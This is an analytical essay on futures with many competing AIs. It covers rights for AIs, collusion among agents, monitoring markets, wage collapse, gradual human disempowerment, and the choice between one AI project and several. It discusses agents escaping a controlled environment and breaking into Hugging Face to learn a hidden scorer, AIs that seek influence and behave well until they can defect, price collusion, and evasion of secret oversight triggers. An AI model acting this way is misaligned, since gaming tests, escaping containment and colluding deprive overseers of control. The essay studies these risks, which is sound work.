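| Neither attacks | 3,000 / 3,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Under present law, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, fighting back earns 1,000 instead of nothing. If the other side is peaceful, a surprise attack earns 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each. This is another prisoner's dilemma, like the one that keeps suppliers from pausing. The figures are invented, but the result holds as long as their order stays the same.

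Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion can't expect anything worse. Law-following AI avoids this problem because its designers build it to obey the law, so they don't need to threaten it. Salib and Goldstein consider what happens if the designers partly fail to build such an AI.

A right not to be deleted is an obvious remedy to consider, but it would still let people make AIs work for them nearly all the time. In the column for this right, an "attack" by people therefore means exploiting AIs, not destroying them. AIs would get 1,500 by putting up with this and 1,000 by fighting, so they would obey. People would get 3,500 by exploiting AIs and 3,000 by leaving them alone.

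But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to divide with the AIs. People would need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement, and AIs would need more than 1,000, so no split would satisfy both. AIs would also have reason to doubt that people would keep the promise, since people lose something with every concession. If people expected AIs to grow stronger, they might want to attack while they could still win.

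### Computing time for a vaccine

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. An AI and its owner could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no courts left to enforce it. But they could make ordinary bargains. In Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib gives the example of an AI that cures one kind of cancer in return for computing time, which it uses for its own odd purposes. If either side cheated, a court could still order it to deliver.

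Suppose each side gains 3 from an honest trade. Without courts, a side that takes the goods and doesn't pay gains 5, so nobody trades. If damages and legal costs reduce the cheat's gain to 2, both sides do better by being honest. A successful attack gains 5,000, far more than one trade, but the two sides can keep trading, and after 1,667 honest trades each has gained 5,001.

AIs would need property rights as well, since otherwise their owners could take whatever they earned. They would also need the right to sue for harm, since otherwise someone could force them to work by threatening to delete them. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a good reputation might serve the same purpose as contracts. His phone had recently been stolen in Britain, and he was unlikely to go to court because that would cost more than the phone. Salib replied that reputation works best among people who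 deal with each other repeatedly, and that strangers need courts to make large, complicated deals.

There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But both sides were human in these cases, and a much more capable AI might find it easier to do without trade with people than either side did to do without trade with the other.

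The repeated game is also less reassuring if an AI discounts the future, valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 gained from an attack. A 0.1 percent chance after each trade that the relationship ends has the same effect. Either figure would have to be below 0.06 percent for trade to be worth more than an attack. Real trades might be worth far more than 3, or take place millions of times a day, but an AI that expected to need people for only a few more years would have much less reason to keep the peace.

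Rights also make peace possible, but not certain. In the table's last column, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein say that granting the rights would itself help, because it would show AIs that people intended to cooperate.

They treat all AIs as a single player, which fits Hanson's scenario badly. They defend this by saying that the first AI of this kind might be the only one that mattered, even if it ran as millions of copies. With many rival AIs, one might attack even though the rest preferred to trade. The others would then lose their human customers, so they might have good reason to stop it. A two-player game can't show which of these effects would be larger.

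### When people have little left to sell

Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs could have reason to trade with people even if AIs did everything better. They rely on the theory of comparative advantage, which economists use to explain why a rich country buys from a poor one. They imagine a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because she would give up $500 in fees by doing the return herself.

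An AI can copy itself, so it won't run short of time as the lawyer does. It may run short of chips or energy instead, and which is scarcer could decide whether people are worth hiring. Suppose an AI needs an hour of chip time and one unit of energy to repair a server, while a human needs no chips but 50 units of energy for food, heat and other needs. If an hour of chip time is worth $100 and a unit of energy $1, the repair costs the AI $101 if it does the job itself and $50 if it keeps a human to do it. If energy rises to $10 a unit, those costs become $110 and $500. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

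People might still be safe if the AIs would lose too much by going to war. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40 percent of the original resources on average, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gives each more than that.

The same reasoning is much less reassuring when one side is far stronger. Suppose AIs had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 5 percent of resources. If they fought, the AIs could expect about 90 percent of the original resources and people about 5 percent. Peace would still be better for both, but people could be sure of keeping only about 5 percent and could bargain for at most 10, however much they legally owned. In a very rich world this might still pay for Hanson's comfortable retirement. But people would have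 it because the AIs wanted to avoid a destructive war, and the law would have failed to protect the rest of their property.

Rights could also make AIs more dangerous, since an AI with money can buy computing power, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights hardly matter for AIs that people can easily control or for AIs that could defeat people with almost no loss to themselves. For those in between, they say, war is practically certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. They admit that the delay might give an AI time to become unbeatable. They would let AIs keep their rights only if the AIs didn't use their wealth to become better at harming people, and they would not give AIs a right to privacy or a right to copy or improve themselves.

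Their reply relies heavily on the claim that war would otherwise be practically certain. If partly misaligned AIs would mostly follow instructions, as current products do, giving them money would add a danger without removing one.

### Property without trade

Guive Assadi thinks AIs might respect human property even if people had nothing to sell. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other forty-nine American states don't confiscate everything in Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion even without federal property. They could change the Constitution and would easily win a civil war. He thinks they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. If AIs owned property under the same law as people, they would have the same reason to leave people's property alone.

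This is Hanson's argument about being next, with economic collapse as an additional harm. It also fills the gap that Salib and Goldstein identified, because AIs with savings have something to lose. But the comparison with Alaska assumes that other owners would see the victims as people like themselves, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. A Texan might reasonably think that if Alaska can lose everything, so can Texas, but an AI might not conclude from an attack on humans that it could be next.

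guive takes this objection seriously and discusses three other rules that AIs might settle on. A single AI might own everything if it improved itself so fast that no rival mattered, but he gives only a 5 to 10 percent chance to the kind of software breakthrough that would make this possible. AIs might respect the property only of those that are extremely good at coordinating with each other. Or they might simply respect AIs' property and nobody else's.

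He doubts that AIs will be able to coordinate perfectly. Current neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so an AI couldn't prove its intentions by sharing its code. Two AIs might build another to enforce their agreement, but either could hide a back door in it. He is right about today's networks, whose makers can't reliably read their intentions either. But Yudkowsky and Soares are describing much more capable AIs that could redesign themselves so that others could verify their intentions. Human property might therefore be fairly safe for a time and become less safe as AIs learned to verify one another.

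Real examples also give guive's view some support. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his ice cream. Some royal families that ruled in India before the British kept their lands until 1948. But the United States took the Cherokees' land despite its treaties with them. guive thinks this was a mistake that harmed the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers. Even if he is right, American settlers' property remained secure enough for the economy to grow, so taking property from a clearly defined group need not frighten everyone else. He regards the British colonisation of Tasmania as the most plausible case of the stronger side benefiting from taking everything. He concludes that people would be in most danger if a separate and very powerful society of AIs suddenly confronted them, and safer if many kinds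 of AI gradually joined human organisations.

He also expects AI rights to encourage better alignment. If an AI could keep its wages, a supplier that had spent $1 billion training it would get the money back only if the AI wanted to repay it, so suppliers would have to learn how to build AIs that would want to. But they would also have a reason to move to a country where AIs had no rights.

### Do AIs check one another or combine?

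AIs can already act together at people's expense in a small way, by keeping prices high. Suppose two AI agents sell the same service for different firms, and each earns 5 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 8 that day, but its rival then cuts its price too, and both earn 1 a day from then on. Over two days, an agent earns 9 by undercutting and 10 by keeping its price high. The agents can keep prices high without sending each other messages, so American law may not forbid it.

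*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Calvano and three other economists showing that pricing programs can learn by themselves to charge more than the competitive price, just by watching the market. An agent that did this would be serving its owner well and cheating only the customers, so it would not be evidence of a plot against people in general. But it does show that AIs with different owners won't necessarily keep each other from cheating, even when they compete for the same customers.

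The attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence about how agents behave when they can write to each other. Although all the agents came from OpenAI, some refused to take part, but they didn't prevent the attack. Agents from competing suppliers might have exposed one another sooner, or they might have cooperated just as readily.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind take collusion seriously because they think very capable AI may first appear as a network of many limited agents. One agent might find company accounts, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together doing work that none could do alone. Controlling each agent separately wouldn't be enough, so they propose rules for the market in which the agents trade.

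Every agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. Agents would trade inside a controlled environment, and their actions would go into tamper-proof records. Monitors would look for suspicious patterns, such as supposedly independent agents that fix prices or pass money round in a circle. If activity suddenly surged, automatic brakes would slow or stop the market. Other measures would keep any agent or group from acquiring too much power or computing capacity.

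Before taking on risky work, an agent would also have to deposit a sum that it would lose if it behaved badly. Suppose an agent could gain $1 million by cheating, had a 25 percent chance of getting caught, and would keep the $1 million either way. The deposit would have to exceed $4 million to deter it. But an agent without property would be risking its owner's money, so it might not care about the loss, although its owner would. The proposal therefore depends on owners who can control their agents, while Salib, Goldstein and guive are trying to deal with agents whose owners can't control them.

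An independent AI would decide whether an agent had misbehaved and should lose its deposit. If that AI could gain more by joining the agents than by reporting them, the deposit would protect nobody. Tomašev and colleagues accept that no single safeguard will be enough and hope that several different ones won't all fail at once. They add that many of the measures still need development.

Tomašev and colleagues also want to keep the exact triggers for intervention secret, because agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. This is sensible, and financial auditors do something similar. But a secret trigger might give capable agents a reason to attack whoever keeps it. When OpenAI's agents got out of a controlled environment, they broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how a hidden scorer worked.

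## What would people live on, and who would govern, if AIs did most of the work?

Suppose AIs obey the law, many suppliers stay in business, and nobody breaks a contract or takes anyone's property by force. People could still lose their wages, because AIs would do the same work for less. They could also lose their say in business and government.

### Owners, AIs and everyone else

Hanson's Quillette essay distinguishes three groups, which are AIs, owners of AIs or of what AIs need, and everyone else. People in the third group have little to sell except their labour. Some people fall between the last two groups, such as a nurse whose pension fund owns shares in a chipmaker, but a small pension wouldn't replace her lost wages.

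Hanson expects AIs to earn little too. Suppose an AI bookkeeper brings in $5 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Its owner makes a $4 profit each hour, so he runs another copy, and so do his competitors. They keep adding copies until the pay for bookkeeping falls to about $1 an hour, which just covers the AI's chips and electricity. A human bookkeeper would have to accept about the same pay, which wouldn't cover her rent.

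Owning AIs would not be very profitable in the long run either, since anyone could make more of them. The profits would go to people who owned things that are harder to copy, such as land, power stations and patents. Hanson therefore thinks that people could do well by owning such things and would lose little by letting AIs go free.

People outside the AI economy could fall behind even if their wealth kept growing. Suppose they own half of all wealth, and their half grows by 3 percent a year while the rest grows by 10 percent. After 20 years they would have 1.8 times as much wealth as they started with, but only about 21 percent of the total. After 40 years they would have 3.3 times as much, but less than 7 percent of the total.

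Whether they feel richer depends on what they want to buy. Total wealth grows about 4.3 times in the first 20 years. If land prices rise as fast as total wealth, their savings will buy less than half as much land as before, although manufactured goods may be much cheaper.

### Insurance or a basic income

Hanson's "robots-took-most-jobs insurance" needs a clear test for when to pay out. One possible test is whether the share of people working or looking for work falls from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in under ten years.

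The insurance would pay out from assets bought in advance. A financial firm would buy shares in funds that hold stocks, bonds and property around the world, and split each share into two claims. Workers would buy the claim that becomes the whole share if most jobs disappear by a set date, and investors would buy the claim that becomes the whole share if they don't. If investors see a 1 percent chance that most jobs will disappear in the coming year, and don't expect this to change the fund's value, a $100 share would split into a worker's claim worth about $1 and an investor's claim worth about $99.

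Hanson estimates that a worker who earns $30,000 and faces a 1 percent risk each year could insure herself for about $300 a year. But that would replace only one year's wages. To draw $30,000 a year indefinitely by withdrawing 4 percent of her savings annually, she would need $750,000. Insuring that much would cost $7,500 a year, a quarter of her pay. If the annual risk were 0.1 percent, it would cost $750.

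The claims will be expensive once the danger is obvious, so somebody has to buy them before then. The workers who need them most have the least money to spare, so Hanson suggests that benefactors, employers and cities could buy the claims for them. He has promoted the idea for years, and says that even people who are very worried about AI have not taken it up.

The insurance also pays nothing if jobs disappear slowly. If labour force participation fell steadily from 60 percent to 10 percent over 25 years, the drop from 35 to 10 percent would take twelve and a half years, which is too slow to trigger a payout under Hanson's test.

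A basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would avoid these problems. A government could fund it by taxing AI companies, start it after the jobs had gone, and include people who had never bought insurance. In the earlier example, each $100 of wealth in the AI economy grows by $10 in the first year, and each $100 outside it grows by $3. Moving $3.50 from the AI economy to the rest leaves both with $106.50, so a 35 percent tax on the AI economy's gains would keep each side's share at half. This calculation leaves out any slowdown in growth the tax might cause.

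Hanson objects that a country can tax only what it has. The AI economy might be concentrated in a few places, and a country with no chip factories, data centres or AI companies would have little to tax, however many of its people were out of work. The insurance draws on assets from around the world, so it doesn't have this weakness.

Rich countries might run short of money too. Butterick points out in *Extinction-level capitalism* that in 2023 the United States got 48 percent of its revenue from income taxes and 36 percent from payroll taxes. Mass unemployment would reduce both just as more people needed help. Butterick represents people suing AI companies in court, so he is not neutral about the industry, but this point doesn't depend on his view of it.

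A government could combine the two approaches by buying a worldwide portfolio now and paying every citizen a share of the returns. This would cover slow job losses and people too poor to buy insurance. But it would cost far more than insurance, because the government would have to buy whole shares instead of $1 claims.

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, considers competition policy a critical tool, along with changes to political institutions. He warns that without suitable measures, inequality would far exceed anything people have experienced. Competition among suppliers would help by passing the savings from cheap AI on to customers, but it wouldn't increase the supply of land.

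### Why wages might rise before they collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which wages grow at first, then collapse before AIs can do everything. The idea comes from simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh.

An example shows how this could happen. Suppose a unit of some product takes an hour's work on each of ten tasks. There are 100 workers, who can do any task, and 360 machines, which can do only the tasks that engineers have automated. The table shows how many units they make in an hour and what each worker earns.

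| Tasks automated | Units made per hour | Hourly pay per worker, in units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.10 |
| Five | 20 | 0.20 |
| Seven | 33 | 0.33 |
| Eight | 46 | 0.10 |
| All ten | 46 | 0.10 |

Until engineers have automated seven tasks, some machines stand idle because there aren't enough people to do the remaining work, so employers bid up workers' pay. Once engineers have automated eight tasks, there are more than enough workers for the last two, and the spare workers do work that a machine could do. Workers therefore earn only what a machine earns. Their pay falls back to where it started, even though output is higher than ever.

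Pay doesn't fall below its starting point in this example, because people could go back to producing things for one another without machines. In reality, they would also need land, energy and materials to do that, and AIs might bid up their prices. Kulveit and colleagues call the worst outcome absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet their basic needs in a very rich economy.

Most recent models assume much less than full automation. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds a range of conditions in which AI raises wages but reduces workers' share of income, because output grows faster than wages. For example, if workers start with 60 percent of income, and output rises by 50 percent and wages by 20 percent, their share falls to 48 percent. Output per worker always rises in the model, but wages rise only if AI complements human labour instead of substituting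 for it.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models three kinds of workers. AI can replace the first kind in making finished goods. The second kind helps make both AI and finished goods, and the third works only alongside AI in making finished goods. Once AI is good enough, all the replaceable workers move into building AI. They still earn wages because AI can't yet be built without them, so we can learn little from the model about a time when AIs build AIs.

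*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews some of the research on ownership. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo showed in 2022 that automation can increase wealth inequality because the owners of capital receive more of the gains. In the same year, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that a tax on robots was useful only temporarily, while the labour market adjusted. Their result concerns workers who can eventually find other jobs, so it doesn't settle what to tax if there are no other jobs.

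### What recent layoffs show

Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are weak evidence that AI can already replace workers. As Butterick points out, a firm may cut jobs because AI does the work now, or only because its managers expect AI to do it soon and want to act before their competitors.

He describes a technology company that laid off 40 percent of its staff in early 2026 and credited AI. Its shares then rose by nearly 25 percent. When investors respond like that, managers have a reason to credit AI for layoffs whether or not it can do the work.

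Full employment and rising pay wouldn't rule out a later collapse in wages. In the ten-task example, pay more than triples before it falls, so someone watching only wages would see no warning. It would be more useful to track how many tasks still need people and how many people are available to do them.

### Do cleverer agents take more?

AIs that earn only their running costs can't save, but one way they could still become rich is through agency rents, the money an agent can keep because its employer can't check its work. Suppose a landlord living abroad pays his agent $500 for a repair that cost $400. The agent can keep the extra $100 because the landlord can't see the real bill. An AI running a company would have many such opportunities if its owners couldn't follow its work.

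In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argues that machine learning is much better at reaching goals that people can measure than goals they can't. Reducing reported crime, for instance, is easier than preventing crime. An AI that runs a police force could improve its figures by discouraging complaints and hiding its failures. Investors might own very profitable companies but rely on advisers who make them feel influential without giving them real influence.

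People would fix some of these problems by choosing better measures. But as society grew more complicated, they would need AIs to find the faults, and those AIs would also be pursuing something measurable. Christiano thinks people might become richer for a while and never agree on when things had gone wrong.

Christiano also fears that training could produce AIs that seek influence for its own sake. They would behave well at first, because people give useful AIs more responsibility. Later, a war or a cyberattack might cause so many automated systems to fail at once that people couldn't recover, and the influence-seekers would no longer have a reason to behave well. People could also lose control quietly, with generals finding that their orders had no effect. Christiano assumes that developers will not have learned to make AIs try to do what people want, and he says he doesn't know how often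 training would produce influence-seekers.

Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have studied untrustworthy agents for decades without finding that cleverer ones are worse. Most of their models assume that agents reason perfectly, yet the agents usually take only modest rents. Factors such as how much an agent can hide, how noisy the results are, and how easily agents can collude matter more than how clever the agent is. If AIs made everyone's projects twice as valuable, Hanson would expect rents to roughly double too, which would still leave the owners better off.

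He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would be better off with stupid ones. Christiano replied in the comments that the child suffers when the neighbouring king gets cleverer advisers. To keep up, the child has to let the advisers make more and more decisions the child doesn't understand.

Christiano also pointed out that the standard models assume both the employer and the agent are perfectly rational. Hanson said that some models have a less rational employer and still don't produce huge extra rents, but there are very few such models, so this is weak evidence. Another commenter objected that the research assumes courts can enforce contracts, which they may not be able to do against very powerful AIs.

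Hanson could be right about the size of the rents and Christiano about what they lead to. Suppose people start out owning everything and wealth grows by 5 percent a year, but AIs keep one percentage point of the growth on people's wealth and reinvest it at the full 5 percent. After 50 years, people are seven times as rich, and AIs own 38 percent of everything. After 100 years, AIs own 62 percent. This happens without any breakdown or rebellion, and the rent never rises above 1 percent of people's wealth a year.

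This would happen only if AIs could keep what they took and competition did not bid the rent down. An owner who could find an equally good AI that took half as much would switch to it. So Hanson's case again depends on owners having several similar suppliers and being able to tell which AI takes less.

### Companies that nobody steers

Even honest managers might lose control through competition. Suppose one company has people review its AIs' decisions and grows by 5 percent a year, while a rival of the same size skips the review and grows by 8 percent. After 25 years, the first company has only a third of their combined business. Neither company changed its policy, but most of the business is now done without human review.

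Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tells a longer story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that does their managers' work. Those that automate faster make better deals and push out the rest, until a network of automated companies, which he calls the production web, can mine, build and trade without outside help. These companies sell people excellent goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to show a court that they have harmed anyone. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

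Critch tells the story several ways, all with the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and grow faster, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. He compares the process to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, repairing one AI or closing one company would make little difference, so Critch wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make individual AIs safer.

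The best reply is that a company can be fully automated and still serve its shareholders. If its AIs are well aligned, they can work as fast as anyone else's and pay the profits to people, who can spend the money on food and clean water. Competition alone doesn't explain why such a company would lose to one that ignores its owners. Destroying air and water is an externality, which governments could tax.

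But a company that pays dividends has less to reinvest than an equally efficient one that pays none, so it grows more slowly. Over a long enough period, the economy would come to consist mostly of companies that give people very little. Shareholders could prevent this by insisting on dividends, but shareholders who wanted no dividends would end up owning more. The outcome in Critch's story could therefore happen without badly behaved AIs, although it would take much longer.

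Machines that spend their resources on copying themselves would have a similar advantage. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some faulty machines multiply faster than intended. If buyers can't reliably tell them from good ones, prices no longer direct resources to the right uses. Hanson's watchful customers would have to spot the faulty machines while they were still rare.

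### When governments stop needing citizens

Elections are only one reason governments look after people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments also need taxpayers, soldiers, police and clerks. Even a dictator has to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to obey. AIs could do all this work, and a strike or a refusal to carry out an order would then have much less effect.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Its rulers don't depend much on ordinary taxpayers, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found oil. Pensioners also keep much of their political power after they stop working. These examples suggest strong institutions can survive when a government needs some of its citizens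 less. They are weaker evidence about a government that needs none of its citizens, since people still staff Norway's ministries and pensioners' children still work.

A basic income could make this problem worse, because people would rely on the government for their income at a time when it depended less on them. The government could cut its critics' payments without losing any tax revenue. Assets that people own themselves are safer in this respect, though the owners still need courts to protect them.

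People might also have less influence on culture. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an idea that destroyed the people who believed it tended to disappear with them. AIs could keep such ideas going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, other companies' models learned from that writing, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in one of them.

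Sydney did little harm, and people chose to write about it. Culture made mostly by AIs could give people more of what they like. Kulveit and colleagues mention Indigenous artists in North America, who have better tools and larger audiences than before, though their cultures have little power in modern states. Human culture might flourish in the same way while AIs shaped most of what happened elsewhere.

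The argument by Kulveit and colleagues requires AIs to become better or cheaper than people in nearly every role. It also requires people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together, since otherwise they could use their influence over one to regain it over the others. The researchers expect these losses to happen together because money buys political influence and advertising, which help to make more money. But the same connections could also help people. For example, voters could tax AI companies early and use the money to keep elections and newspapers independent.

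### How could the law of property change?

A new machine can take away people's livelihoods without anyone breaking the law. Butterick borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, developed a tomato harvester that only well-funded growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and the change eliminated around 32,000 jobs. Butterick argues that people who lose economic importance lose political importance too. The growers could at least look for other work, and they still had their votes.

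Companies that grew rich from AI could also persuade legislators to change the law. They might ask for compulsory purchase of farmland, priority access to electricity, or limits on lawsuits over pollution. A government that got most of its revenue from these companies would have strong reasons to agree, and it might still pay the landowners fairly and win the next election.

AIs that own property may help to defend people's property against outright seizure, but AIs and people could still have very different interests in taxes, pollution and the use of land. A law that treats every owner alike can still be a burden only to people. Suppose a government taxes land and buildings at 1 percent of their value each year. A family with a $300,000 home pays $3,000. If AI companies bid up prices tenfold, the family owes $30,000 a year and, without wages, has to sell. The family gets $3 million for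 the home, so it isn't poor, but it may have to move somewhere that AIs don't want.

People might not notice if legislators came to rely on AIs to draft laws and judges came to rely on them to interpret those laws. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the law could become too complicated for anyone to follow without an AI's help. A homeowner's rights to his house would then depend on how AIs interpreted the law. Requiring plainly written laws and human judges would reduce the danger, but a country that kept these requirements might make decisions more slowly than its rivals.

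### Would people fight back?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks accounts of gradual decline leave out opposition. Jedlička (2026) points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these accounts describe many ways one harm makes another worse, but none that involve people slowing the process down. He cites the historian Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

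Jedlička also argues that expectations can matter more than the technology. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Fear of AI could similarly cause strikes, bans or violent conflict before AIs could run anything. He calls such a disruption a social singularity. It could protect people's influence, but it could also destroy the peaceful, lawful conditions that Hanson's scenario depends on.

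The criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but he thinks most would be poorly directed, and that countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

Resistance would become harder with time. In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Christiano compared advanced AIs to 100 billion new employees. Once people had delegated their work to that many AIs, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AIs would be strong enough to stop them from taking it back. People would have the best chance of resisting while they could still run the economy themselves. But if wages rise before they collapse, most people will be getting richer during that period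 and will see the least reason to resist.

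## How does it compare with one dominant AI project?

Many of the dangers in Hanson's scenario come from rivalry. Several people have recommended a single dominant AI project because it would remove some of that rivalry. But it would also remove the competitors that Hanson expects unhappy customers to switch to.

### Three routes to a single project

A supplier might break away from its rivals, most plausibly by automating its research and keeping the speed-up to itself for a long time. Only its owners would have chosen this outcome. Forethought suggests several ways a government could prevent it. Outside supervisors could watch how the leader trains and uses its models. The law could also require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might even have to sell its rivals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained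 with a tenth as much effective computing power, so that rivals could run and improve those models themselves.

Forethought expects high costs to reduce the number of AI projects, but not necessarily to one. If a frontier model costs $100 billion to train and the market is worth $250 billion, two suppliers can split the revenue evenly and each make a profit of $25 billion, but a third would push all of them into loss.

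A government could also merge its country's projects, or close all but the leading one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have its own project to build superintelligence. He thought the companies might stay private and work for the government under contract, much as aircraft makers do.

Several states could also build AI together. In 2025 Rose Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill suggested Intelsat as a model, which the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run a shared network of communications satellites. Members voted according to their stakes, so the United States could lead without owning the whole system. Other proposals for international AI projects wouldn't produce a single project. A European "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva,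 would add a public competitor to private developers unless governments also closed them down.

These routes differ in who controls the project and which rivals remain. A breakaway company answers at first to its shareholders, a merged project answers to one government, and a joint project needs the consent of several governments. A merged American project would probably still face a Chinese rival, so it would not be a singleton. Only a joint project that included China, or a very large breakaway, would come close to being one.

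### The case for one project

A single owner would find it much easier to slow down. In the earlier example of four suppliers, each carried on because it would have lost 3 by pausing and gained only 1 in extra safety. An owner of all four would gain 4 from each pause, which outweighs the loss of 3, so it would pause. It would also lose less business, since its customers would have no rival to go to. And it could stop as soon as it saw a reason to, without negotiating an agreement with competitors or checking whether that agreement would be an illegal cartel.

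Aschenbrenner puts more weight on security and control. He argues that no start-up can protect its models against a determined foreign intelligence service. He also thinks a power comparable to nuclear weapons belongs under a military chain of command and an elected president, and that leaving it to the chief executives of a few companies would be reckless. His argument is strongest for someone who expects AI to matter mainly as a weapon. It also relies on courts, legislators and officers continuing to restrain a president who controls the world's strongest AI.

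The risk of theft also grows with the number of projects. If spies had a 50 percent chance of stealing a single project's model, they might have only a 33 percent chance with each of three projects because they would spread their efforts, but they would have a 70 percent chance of stealing at least one model. If the three models were about equally good, one theft would be nearly as harmful as the theft of the single project's model. Three projects would be as safe as one only if better security cut the chance of theft at each to about 21 percent.

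Forethought accepts that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but doubts that this is decisive. A single project would be a more valuable target, so foreign governments might attack it sooner and with more resources. If it grew large enough, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. The government could also require every supplier to have strong security, or provide it. Critics reply that an industry is only as secure as its most careless member, which seems right if that member has a model worth stealing.

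### Ten draws or one?

Another argument for a single project applies even if the projects are not rivals. Each project that builds very capable AI takes some risk that the AI will turn out to be dangerously misaligned. If one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, there should be as few projects as possible.

If each project independently has a 5 percent risk of building a dangerous AI, the chance that ten projects all avoid building one is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. The risk that at least one does is therefore about 40 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single project. With three projects, the risk is about 14 percent.

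The combined risk is lower if projects share methods. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance that the training method everyone uses has a fatal flaw, and each project has a further 2 percent risk from its own mistakes. The risk for one project is still about 5 percent, but the risk that at least one of ten fails is about 21 percent instead of 40. However, a shared flaw would affect every project at once, so nobody would have a safe AI to use in response.

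Regulation can reduce the risk at each project, but to bring the total for ten projects down to 5 percent, it would have to cut each one's risk from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent, which would be hard for a new agency. For three projects, cutting it to 1.7 percent each would be enough. The single project's risk could also be higher than 5 percent. If the government put someone careless in charge and the risk rose to 15 percent, three private projects at 5 percent each would be slightly safer.

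Safe AIs might also stop dangerous ones. If other suppliers' AIs could contain nine out of ten dangerous AIs, each of ten projects would add a risk of only 0.5 percent, and the total risk would be 4.9 percent. That is about the same as the risk from a lone project, which would have no equally capable AI to contain its mistakes. With three projects, the other suppliers' AIs would need to contain about two out of three dangerous AIs to bring the total down to the same level.

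Supporters of centralising doubt that defence would work that well. They argue that people are easy to kill, whereas an AI that has been copied is hard to destroy, and that a dangerous AI could gain control by threatening people without killing everyone. Giving an aligned AI a three-month head start on a misaligned one might not help much. Nobody has good evidence on this yet. Hugging Face contained OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but those agents were pursuing a test score.

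A single project can also take the risk many times. If it trains ten successive models, each with an independent 5 percent risk, its total risk is the same 40 percent. The number of projects matters only because it affects how many risky models people build. The advantage of a single project is that one decision can stop the training of more risky models after a near miss.

The same mathematics applies to good results. If each of five projects has a 40 percent chance of discovering how to build highly capable AI safely, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 percent. Defenders of many projects argue that one careful company could then show that safety is affordable, leaving competitors no excuse for neglecting it. But competitors would still have to learn and adopt the method. A company that had spent billions on it might keep it secret, and less careful rivals might not wait to learn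 it.

### What rivals protect

With several suppliers, no single group controls the best AI. Anyone who tried to use AI against the public would face others with similar AIs and good reasons to object. Rivals also employ most of the people who could recognise a dangerous fault in someone else's model. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. A single dominant project would have had no rivals to pressure it into such a search.

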